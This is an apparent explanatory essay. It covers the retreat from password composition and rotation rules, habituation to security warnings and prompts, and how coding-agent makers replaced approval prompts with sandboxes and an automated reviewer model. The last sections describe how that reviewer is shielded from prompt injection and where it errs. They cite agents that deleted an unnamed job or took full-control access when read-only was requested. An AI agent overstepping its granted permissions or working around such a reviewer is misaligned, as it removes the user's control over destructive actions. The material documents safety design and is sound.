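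Sophos News (2017), published by a security company, defended Burr by arguing that giving no advice, or heavily qualified advice, wouldn't have saved the world from bad passwords. But Burr and his colleagues had heavily qualified their advice. Organisations could copy the rules on composition and regular changes into a policy in two lines, which left no room for the warnings about missing data.

### From advice to prohibition

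NIST had an early chance to reconsider in December 2011, when it published a revision of the guideline. Weir and colleagues had shown more than a year earlier that the scores failed against real passwords. In *Password scheme design tool*, a post to a university mailing list, Morgan (2011) noted that the document had grown from 54 pages to 109 and that the appendix still had "a lot of material about password entropy", though he had not checked whether the details had changed.

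The UK moved first, in 2015, when GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, issued password guidance that drew on research led by Angela Sasse at University College London. Bentham's Gaze, a blog written by her colleagues, who have an interest in the story, reported that NIST's 2017 text largely took the same approach. The blog also reported that Ciaran Martin, who headed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared following the older policies to memorising a new 600-digit number every month.

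NIST withdrew its support for both rules in June 2017. The 2017 edition lists Burr among its authors, so he helped replace his own guidance two months before newspapers reported his regret. The consultancy Secure Ideas (2018) pointed out that the advice against periodic changes used SHOULD, while the new blocklist and the limit on login attempts used SHALL. Organisations therefore had to add the new safeguards but could keep the old rules.

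Microsoft dropped password expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows in 2019. NIST turned its advice against password expiry into a prohibition in 2025.

In 2004, the process had taken months. Burr and colleagues circulated their draft in January, and the first version came out in June. Comments closed on 15 March, according to the slides *NIST E-Authentication Guidance SP 800-63* (Burr, 2004). Between the draft and the first version, NIST doubled the chance of a successful guess it would tolerate at Level 1 and quadrupled it at Level 2. It also raised the minimum size of the basic dictionary from 1,000 entries to 50,000.

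The latest revision took almost four years. Temoshok and colleagues released a first draft on 16 December 2022, a second on 21 August 2024 and the final text on 31 July 2025. NIST received nearly 6,000 comments across four volumes, which also deal with checking identity documents and with using one organisation's login at another, so the total is weak evidence of how closely anyone examined the password rules.

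The drafts let outsiders see the rules before they became binding. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the second draft's list in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules* and approved of it. In that draft, NIST required eight characters and recommended 15. Eleven months later, it made 15 compulsory for any password that is an account's only protection.

### What NIST requires instead

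The two prohibitions are part of a longer list of requirements. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 15 characters when the password is the only factor, and at least eight when the user must also present something else, such as a code from a phone. Systems should allow a maximum length of at least 64 characters, and they must check the whole password instead of cutting it short.

When a user chooses a password, the system must compare it with a blocklist of common, expected or leaked passwords. The list may include dictionary words, the name of the service and the username. If the password is on the list, the system must reject it, explain why and offer advice on choosing a better one. Without that advice, the user may add a character to the rejected password and try again.

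An attacker who gets at most 100 consecutive guesses will try the most popular passwords first, so the blocklist has to cover the passwords they would try within that limit. NIST advises against very large lists because they add little protection against online guessing and reject more of the passwords people want.

The blocklist and the attempt limit do little against a thief who has stolen the file of hashes. For that case, NIST relies on password length, salts and deliberately slow hashing. It also recommends a further step that uses a secret key stored separately from the file, so that a thief who takes only the file cannot usefully test guesses.

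Set against the jobs that the old rules did, the requirements look like this:

| Danger | Old safeguard | 2025 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People choose obvious passwords | Composition rule | Blocklist, longer minimum, advice after a rejection |
| An attacker guesses at the login page | Lockout, with rotation to restart the search | Limit on failed attempts |
| A thief cracks stolen hashes | Composition rule and rotation | Length, salts and slow hashing |
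| The organisation learns of a theft | Forced change, since 1985 | Forced change |
| Nobody notices a theft | Rotation | No direct substitute where a password is the only factor |

The last row is the weak point. The higher two of NIST's three current assurance levels require users to log in with two factors, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. At the lowest level, NIST only recommends offering a second factor. If an account has only a password, a thief who steals it can keep reading the owner's email until there is some evidence of the theft. Rotation sometimes cut off such a thief, though it worked badly when people just edited their old passwords.

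NIST also requires systems to work with password managers, programs that generate and store passwords for the user. This brings back an idea from 1985, when Brand and Makey wanted computers to generate every password. With a manager, a person can have a long random password for each account without remembering any of them.

### Seven years to advice, fifteen to prohibition

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
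| 1985 | US standard sets a one-year maximum and requires no mix of characters |
| 2004 | NIST gives points for composition rules and sets no interval for changes in its password appendix |
| 2010 | Zhang, Weir and their colleagues publish evidence against rotation and NIST's scores |
| 2011 | NIST revises the guideline and keeps an entropy appendix |
| 2015 | GCHQ issues new UK guidance |
| 2017 | NIST advises against both rules |
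| 2019 | Microsoft removes expiry from its recommended Windows settings |
| 2025 | NIST prohibits both rules |

The UK changed its guidance five years after the 2010 studies. NIST advised against the rules after seven years and prohibited them after 15. *Users Are Not the Enemy*, a 1999 paper by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, had already documented the trouble that password policies caused staff. Counting from that paper, NIST took 18 years to advise against the rules and 26 to prohibit them.

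The need to find a substitute doesn't explain the wait, because Burr and his colleagues had already described a dictionary check in 2004 and given it as many points as a composition rule. In 2010, Weir and colleagues found that blocking 50,000 common passwords worked far better than a length rule alone.

Public consultation doesn't explain most of the delay either. Even at the pace of its latest revision, NIST could have started after the 2010 studies and finished by 2014. Some caution was reasonable, because one of those studies covered a single university and the other relied mainly on RockYou passwords. But the rules themselves had never had even that quality of evidence to support them.

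### Herley's argument that nobody can disprove a security rule

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the delay has a deeper cause. His paper *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) starts from the point that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but years without one prove nothing about the future. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't show the password is secure, because a break-in could still happen.

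If an expert claims that a password must contain a symbol to be secure, no observation can refute the claim, whether or not it is true. Refuting it would require showing that some password without a symbol is secure, and nobody can establish that any password is secure.

By contrast, a claim that some measure is enough can be refuted by a single successful attack. An expert who says that an eight-character password with a symbol will keep attackers out is proved wrong the first time one gets in. So experience can show that people need more protection, but never that they need less. Rules accumulate because, as Herley writes, new attacks justify adding measures but "no possible observation argues one out".

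The result can be instructions that nobody could follow. Herley cites a calculation for a person who uses a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts. The person has to memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 525 for which password belongs to which account. The total is equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

An expert could retreat to the milder claim that a measure improves security. Then researchers could compare people who use it with people who don't. But if both groups suffer equally, the expert has three replies:

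- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have found an easier way in for now, and could return to this one later.
- The attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves that, two groups of ten million would have about ten victims and five. Chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

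Each of these replies may be correct, which makes them hard to answer. Herley would require the expert to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and there is no difference, the claim is false. In *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, an interview IEEE published in 2017, he advised IT managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong, and to worry about any policy for which they could not do this.

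### How well the argument fits the history

GCHQ withdrew these two rules the year before Herley's paper appeared, and NIST did so the year after. Herley's logic is sound, but a standards body doesn't need to prove that a rule is unnecessary before dropping it. NIST never showed that a password that never changes is secure. It only had to conclude that requiring regular changes did too little good for the trouble it caused, and that other safeguards would work better.

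The claims behind the rules were also more testable than Herley allowed. He wrote that NIST's guideline rested on unfalsifiable assumptions, which is fair for the assumption that an attacker will try to guess a given password. But the guideline also gave numbers. At Level 1, no more than one password in 1,024 was supposed to fall within the permitted number of guesses. This is a claim that a safeguard is enough. Herley agrees that people can refute such claims, and Weir and colleagues refuted this one.

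Burrows himself had said in 1985 that, for rotation, the new password had to be independent of the old one. Anyone with a set of successive passwords could have checked whether people's choices met that condition. Zhang and colleagues did so 25 years later, after a university gave them its old password files, and they knew of no one who had done so earlier.

For those 25 years, the main obstacle was a lack of data. Administrators held the data but had good reasons not to share it, as NIST complained in 2004. Herley's argument better fits the years after 2010, when defenders of rotation could still reply that it might stop an unnoticed intruder, and no study of password files could prove them wrong.

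Arguments of this type face a philosophical objection. Spring, Moore and Pym argue in *Practicing a Science of Security* that many complaints about whether security research can be scientific depend on logical empiricism, a school of philosophy whose views later scholars have largely modified or rejected. Spring also argued, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, that security work already looks much like other sciences. If so, researchers can abandon a weak idea without a decisive refutation, once enough evidence counts against it and a better one is available. That is a fair description of what happened to the password rules, but it doesn't explain why the change took so long. The incentives of the people who applied the rules explain the delay better than the logic does.

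### Why organisations kept the rules

Around the time NIST changed its advice on password rotation, 73% of respondents in a US workplace survey, published by Habib and colleagues in 2018, had a work password that expired. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, so the share may not match the whole workforce. The figure is also only a baseline and doesn't show how many employers have since changed their rules.

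Some organisations adopted part of the new approach and kept part of the old. The *Password Management Policy* of the District of Columbia government's technology office (OCTO) requires 14 characters, far more than the old norm of eight, but it still requires a digit and other kinds of character. A federal agency that applied this policy to accounts with no second factor would violate NIST's 2025 standard, because the minimum length is one character too short and the standard forbids composition rules.

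Audits help explain this kind of layering. An auditor checks whether an organisation has the safeguards on a list, and an organisation may have to satisfy several lists. Suppose a company follows NIST's 2017 guidance but has one customer whose contract copies the Defense Department's 90-day password rotation control. The company passes both audits if it keeps rotation, because NIST only discouraged the practice, but fails one if it drops it. Organisations therefore follow the strictest list that applies to them, and advice against a rule has no effect as long as another list requires it.

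The 2025 prohibition changes that calculation for anyone who must follow NIST's rules. A company that must also satisfy an older contract can no longer comply with both by doing more, and has to ask one side to change its requirements.

Contracts also bind many organisations that don't supply governments. Businesses that handle card payments have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which for years required scheduled password changes. Version 4, from 2022, still allows scheduled changes for accounts that rely on a password alone. The alternative is to analyse the security of accounts continuously and adjust access to match, which is much more expensive for a small business.

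From the beginning, departing from an existing rule has been harder to justify than keeping it. Under the 1985 standard, an agency that wanted to depart from a requirement had to ask the Secretary of Commerce for a waiver, show clear savings or better performance, and allow 45 days for an answer. An agency that met only the minimum also had to write down its reasons, but Burrows told it what to write, namely that it had analysed its security needs and that the basic criteria satisfied them.

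Software also made the rules easy to keep. Brand and Makey's adjustable setting let each organisation choose its own password lifetime, but that lifetime then stayed in force until somebody changed it. When Microsoft altered its recommended settings in 2019, a policy that an administrator had configured ten years earlier did not change.

The administrator had little reason to revisit the password rotation rule. If a company drops rotation and an intruder later uses an old password, the person who approved the change may have to explain it. Keeping rotation takes a little time from every employee instead. Bentham's Gaze reported that Sasse had found organisations where each employee spent as much as 30 minutes a day entering, creating and recovering passwords. In a 2014 NIST diary study that she worked on, people logged in or otherwise proved their identity an average of 23 times a day. Some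 had returned their work laptops and refused to log in from home.

Those costs rarely appear in a security team's budget. Sasse's original research began because accountants at BT, the British telephone company, noticed that the cost of password problems at the help desk was tripling every year. The security administrators had not asked for the research. Staff were unlikely to press for change either, since most people in the workplace survey believed expiry worked.

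Some organisations may have had a sound reason to wait. NIST withdrew password rotation as part of a package of changes, and an organisation that only switches off expiry removes a safeguard without replacing it. It still needs a blocklist, a limit on attempts and some way of learning that a password has leaked. A company with eight-character passwords, no second factor and nobody watching for unusual logins might be slightly safer with its 90-day rule than without it, though it would be safer still if it put the same effort into the replacements.

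## Why people stop reading approval requests

People satisfied password rules by making the smallest change the software would accept. An approval request is even easier to satisfy, because one click completes it whether or not the user has read it.

### How attention falls

In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats. Suppose a developer's coding agent requests approval before every command. She reads the first request closely because it is new. It turns out to be harmless, and so do the next 20. Each approval lets the work continue at once, while checking a command means stopping to think. If a command does damage, she may not discover it until days later, and may never connect it with her approval. After a while she recognises the box and approves the request before she has taken in the words.

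*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory from 1970 to explain why people pay less attention to repeated warnings. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it and automatically compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning looks similar, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. This is a poor way to spot danger, because a dangerous request usually appears in the same dialog box as harmless ones.

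When dangerous requests are rare, users can also make fewer mistakes by approving everything without reading it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves them all is right 99.9% of the time. A user who reads every request and catches the dangerous one, but wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones, makes about ten mistakes and is right only 99% of the time. Only the careful user stops the dangerous action, but that user also runs into errors more often in daily work.

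Reading requests also takes time. At 15 seconds each, a user needs just over four hours to read 1,000 requests and find the one dangerous action among them. If the damage would take an hour to repair, the user would save time by not reading at all. It is worth spending four hours to stop an action that would delete a customer database, but the user can't tell from 999 harmless requests which kind of danger to expect.

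Vance and colleagues measured the decline on people's own Android phones. They asked students at a US university to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

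Of the 102 students who took part for long enough, 55 always saw the same warning design. This group rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The other 47 saw a warning that kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations. Their rejection rate also started at 87%, but fell only to 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. They became less careful even though danger was common and they knew exactly what to look for. A developer supervising an agent sees many more requests, a far smaller share of which are dangerous, and has no list of four things to check.

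Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were empty rather than stopped noticing them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it applied equally to both groups, so habituation is a good explanation for the 21-point gap between them. Either cause could explain the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings, and both are present when an agent asks for approval all day.

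In a separate experiment, the same researchers used a brain scanner and an eye tracker to follow people's attention to warnings over five days. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

### The login method that NIST withdrew

The 2025 standard that prohibited password rotation also dropped a login method because people approved requests without checking them. In this method, the user enters a password, and the login page and the user's phone each display a code. The phone also asks the user to approve the login, and the user should tap "approve" only if the codes match. When an attacker who has stolen the password starts the login, the user has no login page to compare with and should refuse.

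Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept this method because it makes people more likely to approve without comparing. They cite "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends repeated requests until the user approves one "to eliminate the annoyance". They give no figures for how often these attacks succeed, but if a user has only a 1% chance of approving any one request by mistake, 50 requests give the attacker about a 40% chance of getting in.

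The replacement requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other. Either the phone displays a code that the user types into the login page, or the login page displays one that the user types or scans into the phone. The code must be random and at least six digits long. It works only once and expires after ten minutes. NIST also recommends limiting how many notifications a service sends to a phone between successful logins.

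Some services instead let the user pick the right code from a short list on the phone. NIST rules this out because the user might guess. A careless tap on a list of three codes is right one time in three, while a random guess at a six-digit code is right one time in a million.

A user who isn't trying to log in can no longer let an attacker in with a tap. In the first version, where the phone shows the code, the attacker has to persuade the user to hand it over, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the bank. In the second, where the user types the code into the phone, the code is on the attacker's screen, where the user can't see it. NIST warns that neither version resists phishing. Honest users also have to type six digits instead of tapping once.

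This remedy suits logins because users know whether they are logging in, so the service only has to confirm that they are taking part. A developer whose agent needs approval to delete a branch is already taking part, and typing a random code would not show that she had read the command. A check for agents would have to involve the content of the action, for instance by making her type the name of the branch.

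### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignore security warnings. In one from 2009, between 55% and 100% of participants ignored a browser's warning, depending on the browser and the website. When other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

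*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to warnings in their own browsers. The data covered 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. Each warning filled the page and let the user continue anyway.

Malware and phishing warnings appeared when a website was on Google's list of dangerous sites. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a website's identity. This can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site incorrectly.

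| Warning | Browser | Warnings recorded | Share clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2.2 million | 7.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,000 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,000 | 18.0% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6.0 million | 23.2% |
| Certificate | Firefox | 11,000 | 33.0% |
| Certificate | Chrome | 16.7 million | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, and how often they heeded each one roughly matched how trustworthy it was. Google's list produced almost no false alarms, whereas an earlier study had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites set off a certificate warning by mistake, so people who had learned to ignore certificate warnings had usually been right.

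Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that false alarms can't explain. Part of it arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, so the same decision was counted again each time. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user who turns away from one faulty site and visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The repeated warnings may also have worn down Chrome users' attention, and the researchers found signs of this in the data from Chrome alone.

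The most common certificate error in Chrome, an issuer the browser did not recognise, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of warnings, and users clicked through 57% of those, about half within 2.7 seconds. Habituation could explain why users dismissed the more common warning faster and more often, but Akhawe and Felt suggest another explanation. An expired certificate may surprise users because the site used to work, while a site with an unrecognised issuer has always triggered the warning.

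Two other results are relevant to coding agents. Technical skill did not seem to help. Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with programmers, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. An extra click did not deter people either. Chrome users proceeded past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people make a single decision to proceed and then click through any remaining steps.

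### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted users to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They replaced the technical wording with a short, plain message, used a bright blue button to lead users back to safety, and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced".

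In an experiment with more than 4,000 warnings for each version, 31% of users turned back at the old warning, and 32% turned back when the warning had new wording but kept the old layout. With both the new wording and the new layout, 58% did. When Google released this last version to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The new warning text barely improved understanding. Felt and colleagues showed people the warning and asked whether ignoring it while checking email might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the email. Only 38% of those who read the old text correctly chose the hacker. With the new text, 49% did, which is about what random guessing would produce.

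The researchers could not tell which warnings were about real attacks, so the higher figure includes people who turned back from safe websites. That does little harm in a browser, where the user usually misses only one page, but refusing an agent's request can stop a task the user wants done. A layout that steered people towards "refuse" would lead them to block more harmful actions, but also more safe ones, and they would soon turn the requests off.

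The improvement probably lasted because certificate warnings are rare. Most Chrome users saw no more than one a month, so they had little chance to become habituated.

### How Windows cut its prompts

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in 2007, often showed users approval prompts. Its User Account Control feature displayed one whenever a program tried to make a system-level change, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Ben Fathi, then a vice president at Microsoft, reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that people at first saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions at the computer, and that 775,312 different programs produced them.

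Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of the prompts. Fathi worried that they did so out of habit, though a high approval rate alone can't show that. There is better evidence from a laboratory test, in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Other people avoided the prompts altogether. According to Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?*, UAC was off in 12% of consumer sessions in late 2007.

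By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had dropped to a third. That share fell partly because people installed less software as their computers aged. But software companies had also rewritten many programs that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. The prompts therefore made Windows safer even when people didn't read them, because fewer programs now had full access to the system.

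Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more selective. The approval rate rose slightly, to 91%. For Windows 7, Microsoft also tested clearer prompts that gave the origin of the file and highlighted verified publishers. With these prompts, 83% of participants in laboratory tests could explain why they were seeing a prompt, but the tests did not measure whether people refused the right requests.

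By default, Windows 7 also stopped prompting users when they changed Windows settings themselves and prompted them only when other programs tried to make changes, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29 less often Microsoft claims* reported that Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

Windows reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights silently. Microsoft now warns that malware can exploit this to install software or change security settings without the user's consent. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a feature that brings the prompts back. Users must authorise every administrative task by proving their identity, for example with a PIN or fingerprint, and Windows then grants the rights for that task alone.

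Microsoft included the new feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it. It was back by the following summer, but off by default, according to Microsoft's *The August 2026 Windows non-security preview update is now available* (2026). It can break programs that expect permanent administrator rights, and Microsoft advises against it on computers that need the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a tool many developers use. Habituation may also return, because people can learn to touch a fingerprint reader as automatically as they click a button.

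### Better requests or a different decision-maker

These cases support two remedies. Designers can leave the decision with the user but make requests rarer and harder to answer without thinking, or they can move the decision somewhere else.

The NIST login codes are the clearest example of the first remedy, because a user can't complete the step by reflex. The remedy's main drawback is the time it takes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) reports an experiment on supervising AI agents in which people approved 24% of unsafe actions when the request spelled out the consequences, compared with 55% for a conventional prompt, but took 33 seconds over each decision instead of 16. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours, so detailed requests are practical only if there are few of them.

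A tool can reduce the number of requests by remembering earlier answers, as Firefox did with certificates. This is risky if the user gave those answers without reading the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a developer's repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a tool turned those approvals into a standing permission, it could keep allowing an action that the developer had approved only out of fatigue.

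Browsers use the second remedy when an attack is certain, showing an error page with no way to continue. Chrome also did this for any certificate error on some important websites, including PayPal and Twitter, and a fifth of all its certificate warnings gave the user no choice.

Firefox went further when a safe website loaded something from a dangerous address, such as a malicious advertisement. It blocked that content and displayed the rest of the page without a warning. Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning, which people may not have believed on a site they knew. Akhawe and Felt think this is why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within a percentage point of its average.

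Moving the decision from the user to a system works well when the system is nearly always right, as Google's list was. But a false alarm can leave the user with no way to proceed, and a missed threat goes through without anyone looking at it. Attackers can also study a fixed rule and find a way around it, as they did with the Windows programs that gained their rights silently. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the decision to automated reviewers, which have to judge what a user meant as well as whether an address is on a list.

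Designers can combine the remedies by having a reviewer settle the easy cases and send the rest to the user. Suppose a reviewer clears 95% of the harmless requests in the earlier example and passes on the dangerous one. The user then sees about 51 requests instead of 1,000, and can study each for 33 seconds and finish in under half an hour. But a user who approved all 51 would still be right 98% of the time, so the temptation not to read them would remain. The user also can't catch dangerous actions that the reviewer has cleared. If the reviewer wrongly clears one in five, the two together can catch at most 80%, even if the user judges every remaining request correctly.

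## How AI labs replaced the approval prompt in coding agents

### What the old defaults asked about

Claude Code and Codex started from very different defaults. In Claude Code's original mode, now named Manual, the agent could read files without asking but needed permission for almost anything else, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A developer who asked it to rename a function used in 12 files and then run the tests could face 13 permission prompts, one for each edit and one for the test command, unless she had approved that kind of action in advance.

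Codex would usually have finished the same job inside its sandbox without asking for approval. It asked when a command needed something outside the sandbox, such as a package from the internet. Trębacz and colleagues call many of these requests mundane and complain about agents that stop every few minutes for permission to fetch google.com.

Claude Code had a sandbox too, but it was optional. Anthropic called it "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who didn't want to set it up could either answer the approval prompts or turn nearly all of them off by starting the agent with the "dangerously skip permissions" option. Codex has a similar setting called Full Access.

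### How users got round the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Neither report includes the number of approved actions that were dangerous. Users may have been reading the prompts less, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Anthropic contrasted the August figure with how users respond to plans. A user can ask Claude Code to study a project and write a plan before it changes anything, and users rejected 39% of those plans. Users clearly do object when they have something to think about. But rejecting a plan tells the agent to keep planning, and the user then says what to change, so a developer who merely prefers a different design also has to reject the plan. A request to run the project's tests gives the developer much less to disagree with. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore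 weak evidence that users were missing dangerous commands.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files, send data or start any other command. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that made the prompt pointless if these are shares of all active users, or about half did if they are shares of only those who wrote rules.

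The proportion of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues give three reasons why too many requests harm security:

- Users switch to Full Access, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.
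- They write rules that are too broad. A "sizable minority" in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks off.
- They approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

The companies can count the first two in their users' settings, but not the third. If a session starts with the checks off, the prompt can't protect even an attentive user, so the 25% figure is better evidence against the old default than the 97% figure. It still doesn't show that those sessions caused damage, and some may have run in disposable containers, where Anthropic says people should use the bypass setting.

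### What developers say about approving requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

One interviewee who read each request called it exhausting. Another said that prompts defeat the point of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

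Developers reviewed code even less when they had a deadline. One said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once it passed a test.

But 76.6% of the developers said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive, questions deletion requests and prefers to carry out any justified ones by hand.

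Some of the users behind the labs' high approval rates may therefore have been paying attention where it mattered. The survey can't show how many, because it relies on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums.

When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted a permanent record of the agent's actions, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time, which is closer to a sandbox than to a second model that approves commands.

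### How Anthropic's reviewer decides

Anthropic calls its replacement for the prompts auto mode and illustrates it with a case adapted from its incident log. A user typed "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs running on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it.

Many actions never reach the automated reviewer. Tools that can only read or search run immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also skip review, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. Narrow standing approvals, such as one for the test command, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad approvals that would allow any shell command or Python program, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

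Some files inside the project are exceptions. According to Anthropic, edits to version-control data, terminal startup scripts, and the agent's own settings normally go to the reviewer even if a standing rule allows them. Such edits could cause code to run later or loosen the limits on the agent.

Deleting a job takes a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer, as do web requests, calls to outside services and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. The reviewing model, which is instructed to block if in doubt, first answers only yes or no. The command runs if the model approves it; otherwise the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it answers.

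Reviewing commands in two stages saves computation because the model does the slow reasoning only for commands that the fast filter has stopped. It also causes fewer interruptions. In a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. However, the second look also releases some dangerous commands that the filter had caught.

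### What the reviewer gets to see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer that the job "definitely" belonged to the user. It also removes tool output, such as web pages and file contents, because an attacker could have hidden instructions there.

This gives the reviewer less information. In the example, it has the words "cancel my job" and a command to delete one particular job, but not the list the agent chose from, so it can't tell whether the agent found the job's name there or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when it also received explanations and tool results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked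 for.

Anthropic has since also given the reviewer the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and sends the result to the reviewer.

A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to the text if something looks like a prompt injection. An attacker therefore has to get past this scan, divert the agent from its task, and make it issue a command that looks to the reviewer like something the user wanted.

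### What counts as the user's permission

Under its instructions, the reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job the user never named, the reviewer should block the deletion because the job might belong to a colleague. In an internal case that Anthropic described in August, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The reviewer blocked it because the request did not cover that much access.

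A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation. To let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, the user has to name the branch, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The permission then covers one such action unless the user makes it a standing one. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block every push until the user withdraws the instruction. However, Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message that contained the prohibition, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

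The reviewer also errs most often in judging consent. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that had got through, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but inferred too much permission from something the user said. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push. Changes to the instructions had not fixed this without doing more harm than good.

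Anthropic keeps changing the list of forbidden actions. In March it had more than 20 entries, including pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current list is far longer and includes disabling security tests and opening a tunnel to the public internet. But Anthropic has also loosened some restrictions, and the agent may now push to the main branch of the project it is working in. A team that wants a person to confirm each push has to add an ask rule.

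### After a block

When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the command from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the reviewer returns no decision, the command doesn't run.

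At Gusto, which Anthropic names as an auto mode customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Anthropic took this as evidence that the reviewer was useful, but the figure would also include any false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

In March, Anthropic wrote that a run with nobody present to take over would end when it reached the limit on blocks. Anthropic says that under the current rules, the blocked command doesn't run but the agent continues the task.

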